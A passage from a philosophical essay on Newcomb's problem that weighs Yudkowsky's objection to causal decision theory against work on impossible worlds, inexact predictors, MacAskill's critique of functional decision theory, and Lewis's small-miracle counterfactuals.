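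Lipman's answer is to look at how people choose. If someone takes the $100 in the original example, we can infer that he thinks the box might be empty, so we add a state in which it is. In an earlier working paper, Lipman notes that logicians have proposed many logics for impossible worlds, but none is obviously the right one for people who are not logically omniscient.

### Fermat's Last Theorem before and after its proof

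Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat stated it in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. Mathematicians before Wiles could sensibly ask what else would be true if the theorem were false, without knowing that they were asking about an impossible world. They learned something new from the proof, so Jago rejects the idea that logical deduction never gives anyone new information.

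Yudkowsky uses this example to explain what is wrong with Bob's reasoning. Before the proof, a world in which the theorem is false was what he calls a "possibly impossible possible world". After the proof, anyone who imagines such a world knows that its mathematics is inconsistent. Yudkowsky thinks Bob is in this later position from the start. The mismatched world is a "definitely impossible possible world", and because Bob can see that it is inconsistent as he imagines it, Yudkowsky says it does not even count as an impossible possible world in the usual sense.

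"Usually" is a little strong, because there is no single accepted logic of impossible worlds. But the mismatched world clearly fails to qualify on Hintikka's account. In his urn model, a contradiction can be hidden only in sentences that nest one "everyone" or "someone" inside another. Jago points out that a person in this model automatically knows everything that follows from what he knows by simple connectives such as "and", "not" and "if". (Jago counts this against the model, since real people miss plenty of those consequences too.) Bob's contradiction involves only these connectives. He knows that if C outputs "one-box", it does not output "two-box", and in the mismatched world it outputs both.

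Lipman's account leads to a similar result if we offer Bob a bet that his choice will differ from his copy's. Bob would not pay a cent for it, so his betting gives no reason to think he regards a mismatch as possible. He uses the mismatched world only when he works out what would happen if he one-boxed.

Yudkowsky's complaint is that the mismatched world is inconsistent, not just unreal. Causal theorists can object that people often imagine things they are certain are false, as Bob does when he asks what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, but this only defends imagining unreal worlds. Lipman draws the distinction in a footnote. If it is raining today, a state in which it is dry is false, but we can describe it without contradicting ourselves. We cannot consistently describe a state in which multiplication works as usual and 200 × 1 is not 200. Similarly, a Bob who is certain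 he will two-box can consistently imagine one-boxing, but he contradicts himself if he adds that an exact copy of him, running faithfully on the same inputs, did the opposite.

Bob's contradiction is easier to see than the comparison with Fermat suggests. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true could not derive a contradiction from its falsity without the proof, which very few of them could follow. They know there is one because mathematicians have told them. Bob can work through every step of his in a minute or so.

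### Philosophers who accept contradictory worlds

Yudkowsky adds that anything follows from a contradiction, a rule logicians call explosion. In the mismatched world, the claim that C outputs "two-box" is true, because the copy's run produced that output. It is also false, because Bob's run produced "one-box" and C has only one output. Since the claim is true, so is the weaker claim that either C outputs "two-box" or the opaque box is full. But C does not output "two-box", so the box must be full. The same steps would prove that the box is empty, or any other claim, which would make Bob's calculation useless.

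Many philosophers do not accept explosion as a limit on what we can reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists four definitions of an impossible world, one of which is a world where some sentence and its negation both hold. Jago uses worlds like this in his discussion of Cresswell. These worlds follow a paraconsistent logic, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. If "C outputs two-box" is both true and false, then "either C outputs two-box or the box is full" is true because its first half is true, even if "the box is full" is only false. So we can no longer infer that the box is full, and the proof in the previous paragraph fails.

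These philosophers also point out that we reason sensibly about things we know to be impossible. In the encyclopedia's example, Thomas Hobbes tried for years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. Mathematicians have since proved this impossible. Yet "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" seems true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed" seems false. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles because their "if" clauses are impossible.

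On Stalnaker and Lewis's standard theory of conditionals, both sentences about Hobbes are true. There is no possible world in which he squares the circle, so there is none in which he does and the rest of the sentence is false. Daniel Nolan and others have argued from such cases that we need impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Berto and Jago (2013) likewise hold that we can suppose impossible things "without collapsing into total incoherence".

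If they are right, Yudkowsky cannot dismiss the mismatched world by appealing to explosion alone. Bob can say that he knows the world is contradictory, that he is reasoning about it carefully, and that he gets nothing in it.

But accepting contradictory worlds does not mean treating all of them as open possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jago tries to distinguish subtle impossibilities from obvious ones. He says it may be an open possibility for some people that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but nobody should regard 0 = 1 as an open possibility. One objection is that his account relies on the length of proofs, and a short proof is not always obvious. This objection is unlikely to help Bob, because the proof of his contradiction is both short and obvious once he has the four premises in front of him.

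Hobbes's case also differs from Bob's because every world in which Hobbes squares the circle is impossible, so anyone thinking about it has to use an impossible world. Bob, however, one-boxes in plenty of consistent worlds. In some of them he was in a different frame of mind at 7AM, and in others his hardware fails. He therefore doesn't need a contradictory world to ask what would happen if he took one box.

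The contradiction also makes it harder to say what Bob would win. Lipman gives an example of what can go wrong when people choose based on contradictory information. Suppose you learn that envelope *a* contains $10 more than envelope *b*, that *b* contains $10 more than *c*, and that *c* contains $10 more than *a*. Then *a* contains $30 more than itself. Lipman doubts that anyone would have sensible preferences among the envelopes after learning this, and his own theory considers only preferences conditional on consistent information.

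At first sight Bob is better off than someone choosing among these envelopes, because $0 is a definite amount of money. But he gets this figure by starting from what the copy did. He could equally start from what he does himself:

1. Bob one-boxes, and he runs without error, so C outputs "one-box".
2. The copy carried out C without error, so the copy one-boxed.
3. The Predictor fills the box if the copy one-boxed, so the box is full.
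4. Bob gets $1,000,000.

These steps use the same facts about the copy and the Predictor that Bob relied on when he watched other people play, and none of them uses explosion. So even if we reject explosion, the mismatched world supports two different answers for how much Bob would win, and his calculation uses only one of them. This is a better argument against Bob than Yudkowsky's appeal to explosion, because it relies only on facts about the game.

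Someone who accepts impossible worlds could block these steps too, since such worlds need not obey any particular rule of inference. The encyclopedia describes impossible worlds in which two sentences are each true but their conjunction is false. These are useful for modelling a database of conflicting witness statements, where we want to draw conclusions from each statement without combining them. Bob can't keep "I one-box" and "the copy two-boxed" apart in this way and still get a payoff, because his winnings depend on both which boxes he takes and what the copy did.

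Bob could also stipulate that in this world the box's contents depend on the copy's act and not on his own. Causal theorists would regard that as the right stipulation, because the copy's act caused the contents and Bob's did not. This is a coherent policy for handling contradictory worlds, but it needs some defence, and calculating P(full | do(one-box)) alone doesn't provide one.

### What Bob has to know

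To see the contradiction, Bob has to know that he and the copy carry out the same computation, that both run without error, and that a computation has only one output (premises 1 to 3). He gets the fourth premise by supposing that the imagined world is actual. He does not need to know what he will decide or what C outputs.

The calculators make this easier to see, because there we know the right answer:

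| What the screens show | Is it possible? | What you need to know to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | Yes | The product |
| Both show 669,168 | No | The product |
| They show different numbers | No | That both machines correctly compute the same product |

You have to do the multiplication to find out that 669,168 is impossible, but you can rule out a disagreement without it, because a disagreement is impossible whichever number is correct.

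The same goes for Bob. If C in fact outputs "two-box", a world in which both he and his copy one-box is also impossible. But he can't know this until he has finished deliberating, and any agent who is still deciding has to imagine such worlds. If he instead imagines that he one-boxes and his copy two-boxed, he can tell that the imagined world is contradictory before he decides.

We should therefore separate Bob's ignorance of his own decision, which is unavoidable, from the mistake that Yudkowsky accuses him of. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that assuming an agent is logically omniscient leads to contradictions when his surroundings can contain descriptions of him, and Bob's surroundings include a complete copy of him. Any reasonable account of his situation has to let him be unsure what C outputs. Philosophers invented impossible possible worlds for this kind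 of uncertainty, but it gives him no reason to be unsure whether C has one output or two.

Bob also doesn't have to be confident that he will two-box. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the copy took one box or both. He still knows that if it took both, a world in which he one-boxes is contradictory. He can see this however confident he is about his own choice, though his confidence affects how much weight such worlds get.

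Bob may not notice the contradiction. Lipman observes that people who are not logically omniscient can react differently to logically equivalent descriptions. Given the rules of the game and premises 1 to 3, "I one-box and the box is empty" is equivalent to "The computation I am carrying out gives one answer here and gave another answer at 7AM", but only the second sounds absurd. Bob's graph contains only the variables he needs for the first description. The contradiction is "visible" to Bob, as Yudkowsky says, only in the sense that Bob would find it if he looked.

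That is enough to make his position hard to defend. In 1962 Hintikka proposed that if we can show someone, by an argument he would accept, that a conclusion follows from things he says he knows, it is irrational for him to keep saying he doesn't know whether it is true. Jago shows that this fails as a general account of knowledge, partly because some arguments are too long for anyone to follow and some people reject valid rules of logic. Neither problem arises for Bob. The argument has four premises, and he already accepts the first three because they are part of the description of the game.

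The situation changes if Bob has doubts about premise 1 or premise 2. Suppose you suspect that the calculator on Neptune has a loose connection. You think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will show the wrong one of the two numbers, and you trust the machine in Mongolia completely:

| | Neptune shows 669,186 | Neptune shows 669,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Mongolia shows 669,168 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

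A disagreement now has a probability of 0.01 and involves no contradiction. If you saw different numbers on the two screens, you would conclude that the Neptune machine was faulty and have no reason to doubt arithmetic. Similarly, if Bob thinks his hardware or the copy's might fail, he can imagine one-boxing after his copy two-boxed without contradicting his beliefs, by supposing that one of them malfunctioned. A small chance of failure would not by itself justify giving such worlds 99 per cent of the weight, but they would at least be consistent.

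Bob might doubt premise 1 because nobody has told him how the Predictor works. In the traditional version of Newcomb's problem, the player knows only that the Predictor has always been right. It might be scanning brains, reading faces or using an inexact model of the player. Even if it is running an exact copy of him, a player who doesn't know this cannot derive a contradiction when he imagines one-boxing with an empty box. The world he imagines would be impossible if he added the facts he is missing, but he has no way to tell. For him it is an ordinary impossible possible world, as a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false was for mathematicians before Wiles.

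## Predictors that are not exact copies

The contradiction in Bob's imagined world arises because the Predictor ran Bob's own computation. The original story, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), requires only that the player have enormous confidence in the Predictor and think its prediction almost certainly correct. How much of Yudkowsky's objection still applies depends on how the Predictor makes its predictions.

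### Shortcuts that provably give the same answer

Yudkowsky uses a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss in discussing predictors that reach an agent's answer by a different method. In the story, a schoolteacher told his class to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss answered almost at once. He had noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all equal 101. There are 50 such pairs, so the sum is 50 × 101 = 5050. A classmate who adds the numbers one at a time needs 99 additions to get the same answer.

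Gauss and his classmate do different computations, but a short proof shows that both must give 5050. If we imagine that neither made an error, but that Gauss got 5050 and his classmate got 5051, we are imagining a contradiction.

Suppose the Predictor runs a quicker computation D instead of Bob's computation C. The argument's first premise was that Bob and the copy carry out the same computation, but the weaker premise that C and D provably have the same output is enough. If Bob one-boxes, C outputs "one-box", so D does too, and the Predictor has filled the box. "I one-box and the box is empty" is therefore still contradictory.

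The shortcut can be very short for a causal theorist like Bob. His rule puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead whatever probability he gives to a full box. If a Predictor knows that Bob cares only about money and applies this rule without error, it can prove in two lines of algebra that he will two-box, without needing his memories or his value of *q*. But this shortcut creates a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If Bob works through the same proof before he chooses, he learns his own decision, and then every world in which he one-boxes contradicts what he believes, including the one where the box is full. The mismatched world stands out as inconsistent only while Bob knows that C and D agree but not what they output.

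Bob must also know that they agree, but he need not be able to prove it. If a mathematician he trusts assures him that the shortcut is sound, he can derive the contradiction from that.

### Prediction by a test that can fail

Some good methods of answering mathematical questions occasionally give the wrong answer. Yudkowsky's example is the Rabin-Miller test, which checks whether a number is prime without looking for its factors. The tester randomly picks a smaller number, called a base, and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. An odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its probability of passing *N* independent tests is at most (1/4)ᴺ, which is less than one in a million for ten tests.

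The number 25 shows how an error can happen. Since 25 − 1 = 8 × 3, the tester raises the base to the third power and then squares the result up to twice, keeping only the remainder after division by 25. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or 24, or if a later one is 24. With base 2 the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 fails and the tester knows it is composite. With base 7 they are 18 and then 24, so 25 passes. Of the 24 possible bases, only 1, 7, 18 and 24 produce this error. Only the choice of base is random, since 25 is composite whichever base the tester picks.

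Suppose the Predictor examines Bob's program by this kind of method. Bob can consistently imagine one-boxing and finding the box empty, because he can suppose that the Predictor was unlucky in its random choices. Even a one-in-a-million chance of error removes the strict contradiction.

It does not remove the difficulty that Yudkowsky found with the two calculators. We can see every digit of a number and still learn from a primality test that it is probably prime. In the same way, Bob could learn something about his choice from the forecast that he had not worked out from his 7AM state, and his four-variable graph cannot represent this.

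Yudkowsky's remedy is to give the output of the agent's computation its own node in the graph and draw an arrow from it to the prediction. He admits that the arrow is "somewhat ad-hoc". A mathematical fact does not influence a test the way rain wets a pavement. The arrow's direction is at least sensible, because whether a number is prime affects its chance of passing a primality test, while rigging the test to report "prime" does not change the number. If the Predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, setting the output to "one-box" gives a 0.999 chance of a full box.

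A causal theorist will say that the arrow assumes the dependence he denies. For an exact copy, Yudkowsky could answer that leaving out the dependence leads to a contradiction. He can't give that answer when the predictor is not an exact copy, so he has to justify the arrow by analogy with the exact case and by claiming that a one-in-a-million chance of error should not matter much.

### A psychologist who is right nine times in ten

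Yudkowsky also considers much weaker predictors, down to one with 90 per cent accuracy. Imagine a psychologist who interviews Bob, compares him with earlier players and never simulates his deliberation. Let *r* be the psychologist's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and let *p* be Bob's confidence that he will two-box. Then:

P(empty | do(one-box)) = P(empty) = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

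P(empty | one-box) = 1 − *r*

As *p* approaches 1, the first line approaches *r*. So a Bob who is all but sure to two-box gets these figures:

| *r* | P(empty \| do(one-box)) | P(empty \| one-box) | One-boxing, causal rule | One-boxing, evidential rule | Two-boxing, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $2,000 |
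| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The two rules disagree only about one-boxing, the option Bob rejects. They agree about two-boxing because he already expects to two-box, so he learns nothing by supposing that he will.

About 100 of every 1,000 one-boxers find the box empty at *r* = 0.9, and about one does at *r* = 0.999. If Bob imagines being one of them, he imagines something improbable but not contradictory, because the psychologist does make mistakes.

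An opponent can still object that Bob gives a probability of 0.9 to finding the box empty if he one-boxes, when only one one-boxer in ten finds it empty. An evidential theorist thinks he is ignoring the record. Bob replies that the record describes people whose temperament led them to one-box, but that he has a two-boxer's temperament, and the psychologist has probably noticed it and left the box empty whatever he does now. This is the ordinary dispute between causal and evidential theorists, and Yudkowsky's charge of inconsistency adds nothing to it.

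Whether there is a contradiction depends on how the Predictor makes its predictions as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a Predictor runs an exact copy of Bob in 80 per cent of games and tosses a coin in the rest. It too is right 90 per cent of the time, and a Bob who is sure to two-box again sets P(empty | do(one-box)) at 0.9. With the psychologist, the whole 0.9 comes from consistent worlds. With this Predictor, 0.8 comes from games in which the copy two-boxed, where Bob's one-boxing would be contradictory, and 0.1 comes from games in which the coin toss led the Predictor to leave the box empty.

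### Whether certainty should change the choice

Philosophers were arguing about perfect predictors long before Yudkowsky wrote. They disagreed partly because "infallible" can mean either that a predictor is never in fact wrong or that it cannot be wrong.

*Two-boxing is irrational* reports that Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first appeared in 1978), take "infallible" in the weaker sense. On their view, even when the predictor is always right, one of the conditionals "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I took both, the predictor would have predicted it" is false. The false one is about the act the agent is not going to perform. If he had performed it, the prediction would have been the same, and so would have been wrong.

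*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English works this way. Suppose a man who insists on eight hours of sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. It sounds true that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. But the paper does not press the point, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how they mean their conditionals. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, notes that Gibbard and Harper recommend two-boxing while admitting that the agent will fare worse.

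That drawback seems harder to accept when the player is certain that the prediction is right. He is then also sure that he will get $1,000,000 if he one-boxes and $1,000 if he two-boxes, which looks like a choice between two known sums. Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Jordan Howard Sobel, among others, debated such predictors. Papers devoted to the question include Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988).

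Sobel later discussed a wider family of cases, in which an agent is sure, or nearly sure, that whatever he does has already been predicted. According to the *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, he thinks some of these cases have no rational solution, because whatever the agent chooses, he would no longer favor it after reflecting on having chosen it. His example is the Samarra problem, named after the tale of a man who flees to Samarra to avoid Death and finds Death expecting him there. But Sobel holds that Newcomb's problem has a solution. A causal theorist would still favor two-boxing on reflection, since a player who becomes sure that he will take both boxes, and that the Predictor foresaw it, still prefers $1,000 to nothing.

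Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, which he defines as certainly actually correct. The arithmetic above makes this plausible. On the evidential rule, one-boxing is ahead by $995,000 at *r* = 0.998, by $997,000 at *r* = 0.999 and by $999,000 at *r* = 1, so each step adds $2,000, including the step to certainty. On the causal rule, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 throughout. Ahmed attributes the contrary intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. His references include Maurice Allais's 1953 paper, the classic source for the finding that people give sure things more weight than expected utility theory allows.

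Leslie (1991) offers a case for the other side that does not rely on a probability of 1. He imagines a symmetrical universe in which a double does whatever he does. He cannot strictly make the double throw a stone, but he can make it certain that the double will by deciding to throw one himself. Leslie insists that this is more than giving himself evidence about the double. If he is right, an agent's decision can be related to his duplicate's act in a way that is neither causation nor mere evidence, and a psychologist's perfect record of predictions would not be enough to create that relation.

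In *Contingent free choice* (2019), Fourny attributes the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to their assumptions about acts not performed. Two-boxers think the prediction is correct but would have stayed the same, and so been incorrect, if the player had chosen otherwise, while one-boxers think it would have been correct either way. Fourny considers both positions rational, given their assumptions about free choice. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), he builds the one-boxers' assumption into a theory of games by having players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds.

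A perfect record does not by itself favour the second assumption, because it covers only the games that people have played, and Gibbard and Harper can consistently imagine a game in which the predictor is wrong. An exact copy does favour it, because a wrong prediction would then be a contradiction. Gibbard and Harper's reply to the perfect predictor therefore doesn't carry over to Yudkowsky's version without further argument.

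Ahmed's point is still a problem for anyone who one-boxes only because the mismatched world is contradictory. A one-in-a-million chance of a hardware fault would make that world consistent, and it would be strange to switch to two boxes on learning of it. The contradiction is more plausibly a symptom of a flaw in the causal rule than the whole reason to take one box.

### Whether "same computation" has a boundary

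The argument so far assumes that we can tell when two physical processes carry out the same computation, or provably equivalent ones. MacAskill doubts this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He is criticizing the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which an agent considers what would follow if its algorithm had a different output, but his objections are also relevant to Yudkowsky's older argument.

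MacAskill first argues that a predictor would rarely need anything like the agent's algorithm. It might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or it might have painted the transparent box the player's favourite colour and expect the player to take it. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, because the link between act and prediction is only statistical. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, suggested that their supporters could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

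MacAskill's complaint about discontinuities starts from a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, that makes people one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Functional decision theory recommends two-boxing in this case. If instead another agent checks for the condition and puts in the money when it will lead the player to one-box, supporters of the theory would presumably recommend one-boxing. But the agent might be very simple, or barely understand what it is doing, and we can arrange such cases in a series where each differs only slightly from the next. The recommendation has to flip somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that so small a physical change could matter so much.

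One reply is that every theory of expected utility has such flips. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change in the odds can reverse their order. Causal decision theory has them too, for example when a coin decides which of two causal structures the agent faces and its bias changes slightly. This only partly answers MacAskill, because in those examples the two acts are almost equally good when the recommendation changes. In his series, the value of one-boxing could jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars between neighbouring cases.

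Yudkowsky's ad hoc arrow does better because its strength can vary. As the prediction depends less on the output of the agent's computation, the chance of a full box given "one-box" can fall gradually, and the value of one-boxing falls with it. But a supporter still has to say which correlations should get an arrow, and the predictor who relies on nationality shows how hard that is.

MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about which algorithm a process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign means the same thing on both calculators, they compute different things, but if it means the opposite on the foreign one, they compute the same thing in different notation. He thinks only our choice of interpretation settles which is the case.

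The contradiction does not depend on settling that question. Suppose both machines work perfectly and multiply 678 by 987. If ours shows 669,186, the foreign one must show −669,186. A world in which it shows −669,168 instead is contradictory, whichever way we read the minus sign. As with Gauss and his classmate, the contradiction arises because one output can be deduced from the other. With an exact copy on identical hardware, Bob can even drop the word "computation" and say that two systems in the same state, with the same inputs and deterministic rules, cannot do different things. His imagined world then conflicts with the rules that govern the hardware instead of with arithmetic.

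MacAskill's further worry is that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process carries out many computations at once, because its states can be mapped onto the steps of an algorithm in many ways. If some part of the American economy happened to match Bob's algorithm under one of these mappings, then imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy. Defenders of functional decision theory can reply that a good account of computation would exclude such matches, and that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation also needs such an account. This shows that others share the problem, but it doesn't solve it. The problem mainly affects theories that have to say what else would change if the output changed. Bob needs only the connection between his own act and the copy's to find the contradiction in the mismatched world.

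As the copy becomes less exact, there is still no natural point at which the contradiction stops being knowable. Suppose the copy lacks Bob's memory of last Tuesday's breakfast. Its inputs differ from his, but Bob may be able to prove that the memory plays no part in his decision, so their outputs must agree. If it lacks his memory of reading Nozick, he may not be able to prove this. The stopping point depends on what Bob can prove, and a cleverer agent could prove the contradiction for less exact copies. MacAskill's complaint would be fair against a theory on which Bob should change his choice at that point. Yudkowsky's objection to the causal rule does not require that change, but it applies in full only to predictors close enough to Bob for him to prove that they must agree with him.

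## The reply that the imagined world is one in which something breaks

A causal theorist can answer Yudkowsky without accepting contradictory worlds or relying on an inexact Predictor. He gives up premise 2, that Bob and the copy both run without error, but only inside the imagined world. On this reading, do(one-box) describes a world in which the computation C still outputs only "two-box", but at 8AM Bob's body departs from C and takes one box.

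The painted calculator screen is similar, because the paint disconnects the screen from the machine without giving multiplication a second answer. An intervention on Bob's act disconnects the act from the process that normally produces it, so it seems natural to read the disconnection as a failure of that process.

Yudkowsky's own rule allows for this reply. He says Bob should never imagine the same computation giving different results on "different (faithful, reliable) instantiations", and a machine that makes an error at 8AM is not a faithful instantiation. But Bob's four-variable graph doesn't represent any such error, so the causal theorist needs a reason to assume one.

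### Lewis's small miracle

The best-developed reason comes from the theory of counterfactuals, conditionals about what would happen if things were different. Gibbard and Harper's version of the causal rule uses them, and the act it recommends depends on how much of the past an agent holds fixed when he imagines acting.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which two friends, Jim and Jack, quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right in a suitable context. He treats the first kind of reasoning as standard and calls the second back-tracking, because it revises the past to fit the supposition. On the standard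 reading, the quarrel still happened and "the same past causes would fail somehow to cause the same present effects", which is the general form of the malfunction reading.

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the failure has to be a breach of those laws. Lewis's example is President Nixon with a button that launches a nuclear attack. Nixon never presses it, but Lewis wants "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" to come out true. He compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses it:

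- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain just beforehand, against the actual laws. Everything then runs lawfully, and the war happens.
- Events obey the actual laws throughout, so the world differs from ours at every moment of its past.
- The extra neurons fire, and then a second small breach stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint stays on the button and the click stays on his tape recorder.
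- The extra neurons fire, and then a vast assortment of breaches removes the signal and every trace of it. The future is exactly like ours.

The conditional is true only if the first of these worlds is the one most similar to the actual world. Lewis therefore ranks the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large, varied breaches of law matters most, followed by keeping the two worlds exactly alike over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small breaches. Approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. As *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* notes, we can give shared laws a lot of weight without requiring the closest world to obey our laws perfectly.

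Lewis calls such a breach a miracle. It violates the laws of the actual world but not those of the world where it happens, because a law by definition has no exceptions in its own world. The world with the extra neurons is therefore consistent.

Now suppose Bob in fact two-boxes, and apply the ranking to worlds in which he one-boxes:

| What happens | Exactly like the actual world until | Opaque box |
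|---|---|---|
| A glitch at 7:59 turns Bob towards one box | 7:59 | Empty |
| A glitch at 6:59, before the copying, turns Bob towards one box | 6:59 | Full |
| There is no glitch, and Bob's whole history is different | Never | Full |

Lewis's ranking selects the first world, where the box is empty, as the causal theorist needs. But the second world also contains only one small miracle. In it, Bob and the copy run the same computation faithfully from 7AM onwards, and the box is full. The first world ranks higher only because it matches the actual world exactly for an extra hour.

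That hour also matters because Lewis does not require the imagined past to match the actual past exactly right up to the act. If someone had struck a match that was actually lying a foot from the matchbox, the match would have needed time to get there, so he allows a short transition in which the past already differs. A Predictor that copied Bob in the last half-second might do so after such a transition had begun. The copy would then inherit the change, and the box could be full even on Lewis's account.

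Some philosophers doubt that the ranking works. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that in many ordinary cases it fails to make the past independent of the present, because of how irreversible physical processes behave. The causal theorist could respond by stipulating that everything before the transition stays as it was. Lewis considers a rule like this and thinks it works well for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, but is too narrow for a general theory because it can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails". A stipulation makes the causal theorist's conditionals clear, but doesn't show that Bob should choose by them.

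### A hand from outside

Near the end of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky gives his opponent, the causal theorist, a less technical version of the reply. The theorist proposes a test in which "some force unknown to the Predictor" presses the one-box button. The player gets nothing, as the theorist expected. The theorist says that this is the only proper way to imagine one-boxing, and that if the force pressed the two-box button for a one-boxer, the one-boxer would see that two boxes are better than one.

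The force has to be unknown to the Predictor. Otherwise, the Predictor could include it in the copy's surroundings, and it would push the copy too. Because the force acts only on Bob, the two runs are no longer alike, so they can have different results without contradiction.

Yudkowsky says that causal decision theory and its rivals are unfalsifiable because nobody can observe the consequences of a decision he did not make. But an experimenter could observe the consequences of pushes. He could take 1,000 players like Bob, of whom 990 were in a two-boxing state at 7AM and 10 in a one-boxing state, and toss a coin to decide which button the force presses for each. The opaque box will be full for about 1 per cent of the players pushed towards one box and about 1 per cent of those pushed towards both, so the first group will average about $10,000 and the second about $11,000. Bob gets the same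 figures when he sets *q* at 0.01, so his calculation correctly predicts this trial.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a supporter of his own theory suggests a different test, in which the causal theorist one-boxes once out of curiosity. With an exact copy, any curiosity that moves Bob at 8AM moved the copy too, so he will find the million. The causal theorist doesn't deny this, but says he would have to predict different consequences for that round than for all the others. Yudkowsky objects that as soon as Bob decides to experiment, he has to raise his estimate for one-boxing from almost nothing to $1,000,000, and for two-boxing from $1,000 to $1,001,000. We would not let a physicist revise his predictions this way whenever someone announced an unusual experiment.

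This is a little unfair to the causal theorist. His estimates change because he has learned something about his state at 7AM, and any theory should let an agent revise his estimates when he learns something. Still, the comparison shows that the test with the outside force measures what players get when their act doesn't come from their own deliberation, while the test with the curious player measures what they get when it does.

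### When neither machine can fail

Suppose Bob is certain that his own hardware and the copy's are working perfectly. He has not finished deliberating, so he is only 99 per cent sure that his state at 7AM leads to two-boxing. To imagine one-boxing, he has to suspend one of his beliefs:

| What Bob believes | One-boxing with an empty box | One-boxing with a full box |
|---|---|---|
| His 7AM state leads to two-boxing | Keeps | Suspends |
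| The copy started from the same state, with the same inputs | Keeps | Keeps |
| The copy ran without error | Keeps | Keeps |
| The copy two-boxed, so the box is empty | Keeps | Suspends |
| His own hardware runs without error at 8AM | Suspends | Keeps |

To imagine the empty box, he has to set aside something he is certain of, but to imagine the full box he only has to suppose that he is wrong about himself, which he already gives a 1 per cent chance. The second supposition requires much less revision of his beliefs, but it changes more of the world. It changes his state at 7AM, the copy's deliberation, the Predictor's action and the money in the box, whereas a slip at 8AM changes none of these.

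We can see how far apart these two measures are by giving Bob's hardware a small chance of failing, where "failing" means that he presses the button C did not select. Bob is still 99 per cent sure of his state and still trusts the copy completely:

| Chance that Bob's hardware fails | P(empty \| one-box) | P(empty \| do(one-box)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
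| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The middle column gives the probability that the box is empty if Bob learns that he took one box. With reliable hardware, Bob would conclude that he had misjudged himself. At a failure rate of one in a million, this explanation is about 10,000 times as likely as a fault. The last column is the same in every row because an intervention sets the act regardless of how it would normally come about. P(empty | do(one-box)) therefore does not measure how often Bob's hardware will misfire. A causal theorist who says that something breaks in the empty-box world has to add that the world's weight in the calculation does not depend on how likely the break is.

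The probability that the box is full, given that Bob takes one box, is not always high. Suppose Bob thinks the chance that he was in a one-boxing state is one in a billion and the chance of a fault is one in a million. If he saw himself take one box, he should suspect a fault, and P(full | one-box) would be about one in a thousand. An evidential theorist will want to rule this case out by saying that a misfire is not an act, and Yudkowsky's supporters can say the same about the causal theorist's imagined world.

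### Whether a slip can count as a choice

Bob can imagine that premise 2 is false even though he believes it, contrary to a simpler objection that might be raised, because every counterfactual supposes something that the speaker takes to be false. Even if he is certain that his hardware will work, he can describe without contradiction a world in which it doesn't. If the laws of nature guarantee that it will work, Lewis's point about miracles applies, since the world in which it fails has slightly different laws. A tiny miracle can change what a calculator shows, but it can't change the value of 678 × 987. The causal theorist therefore has to suppose that the machine breaks and leave C unchanged.

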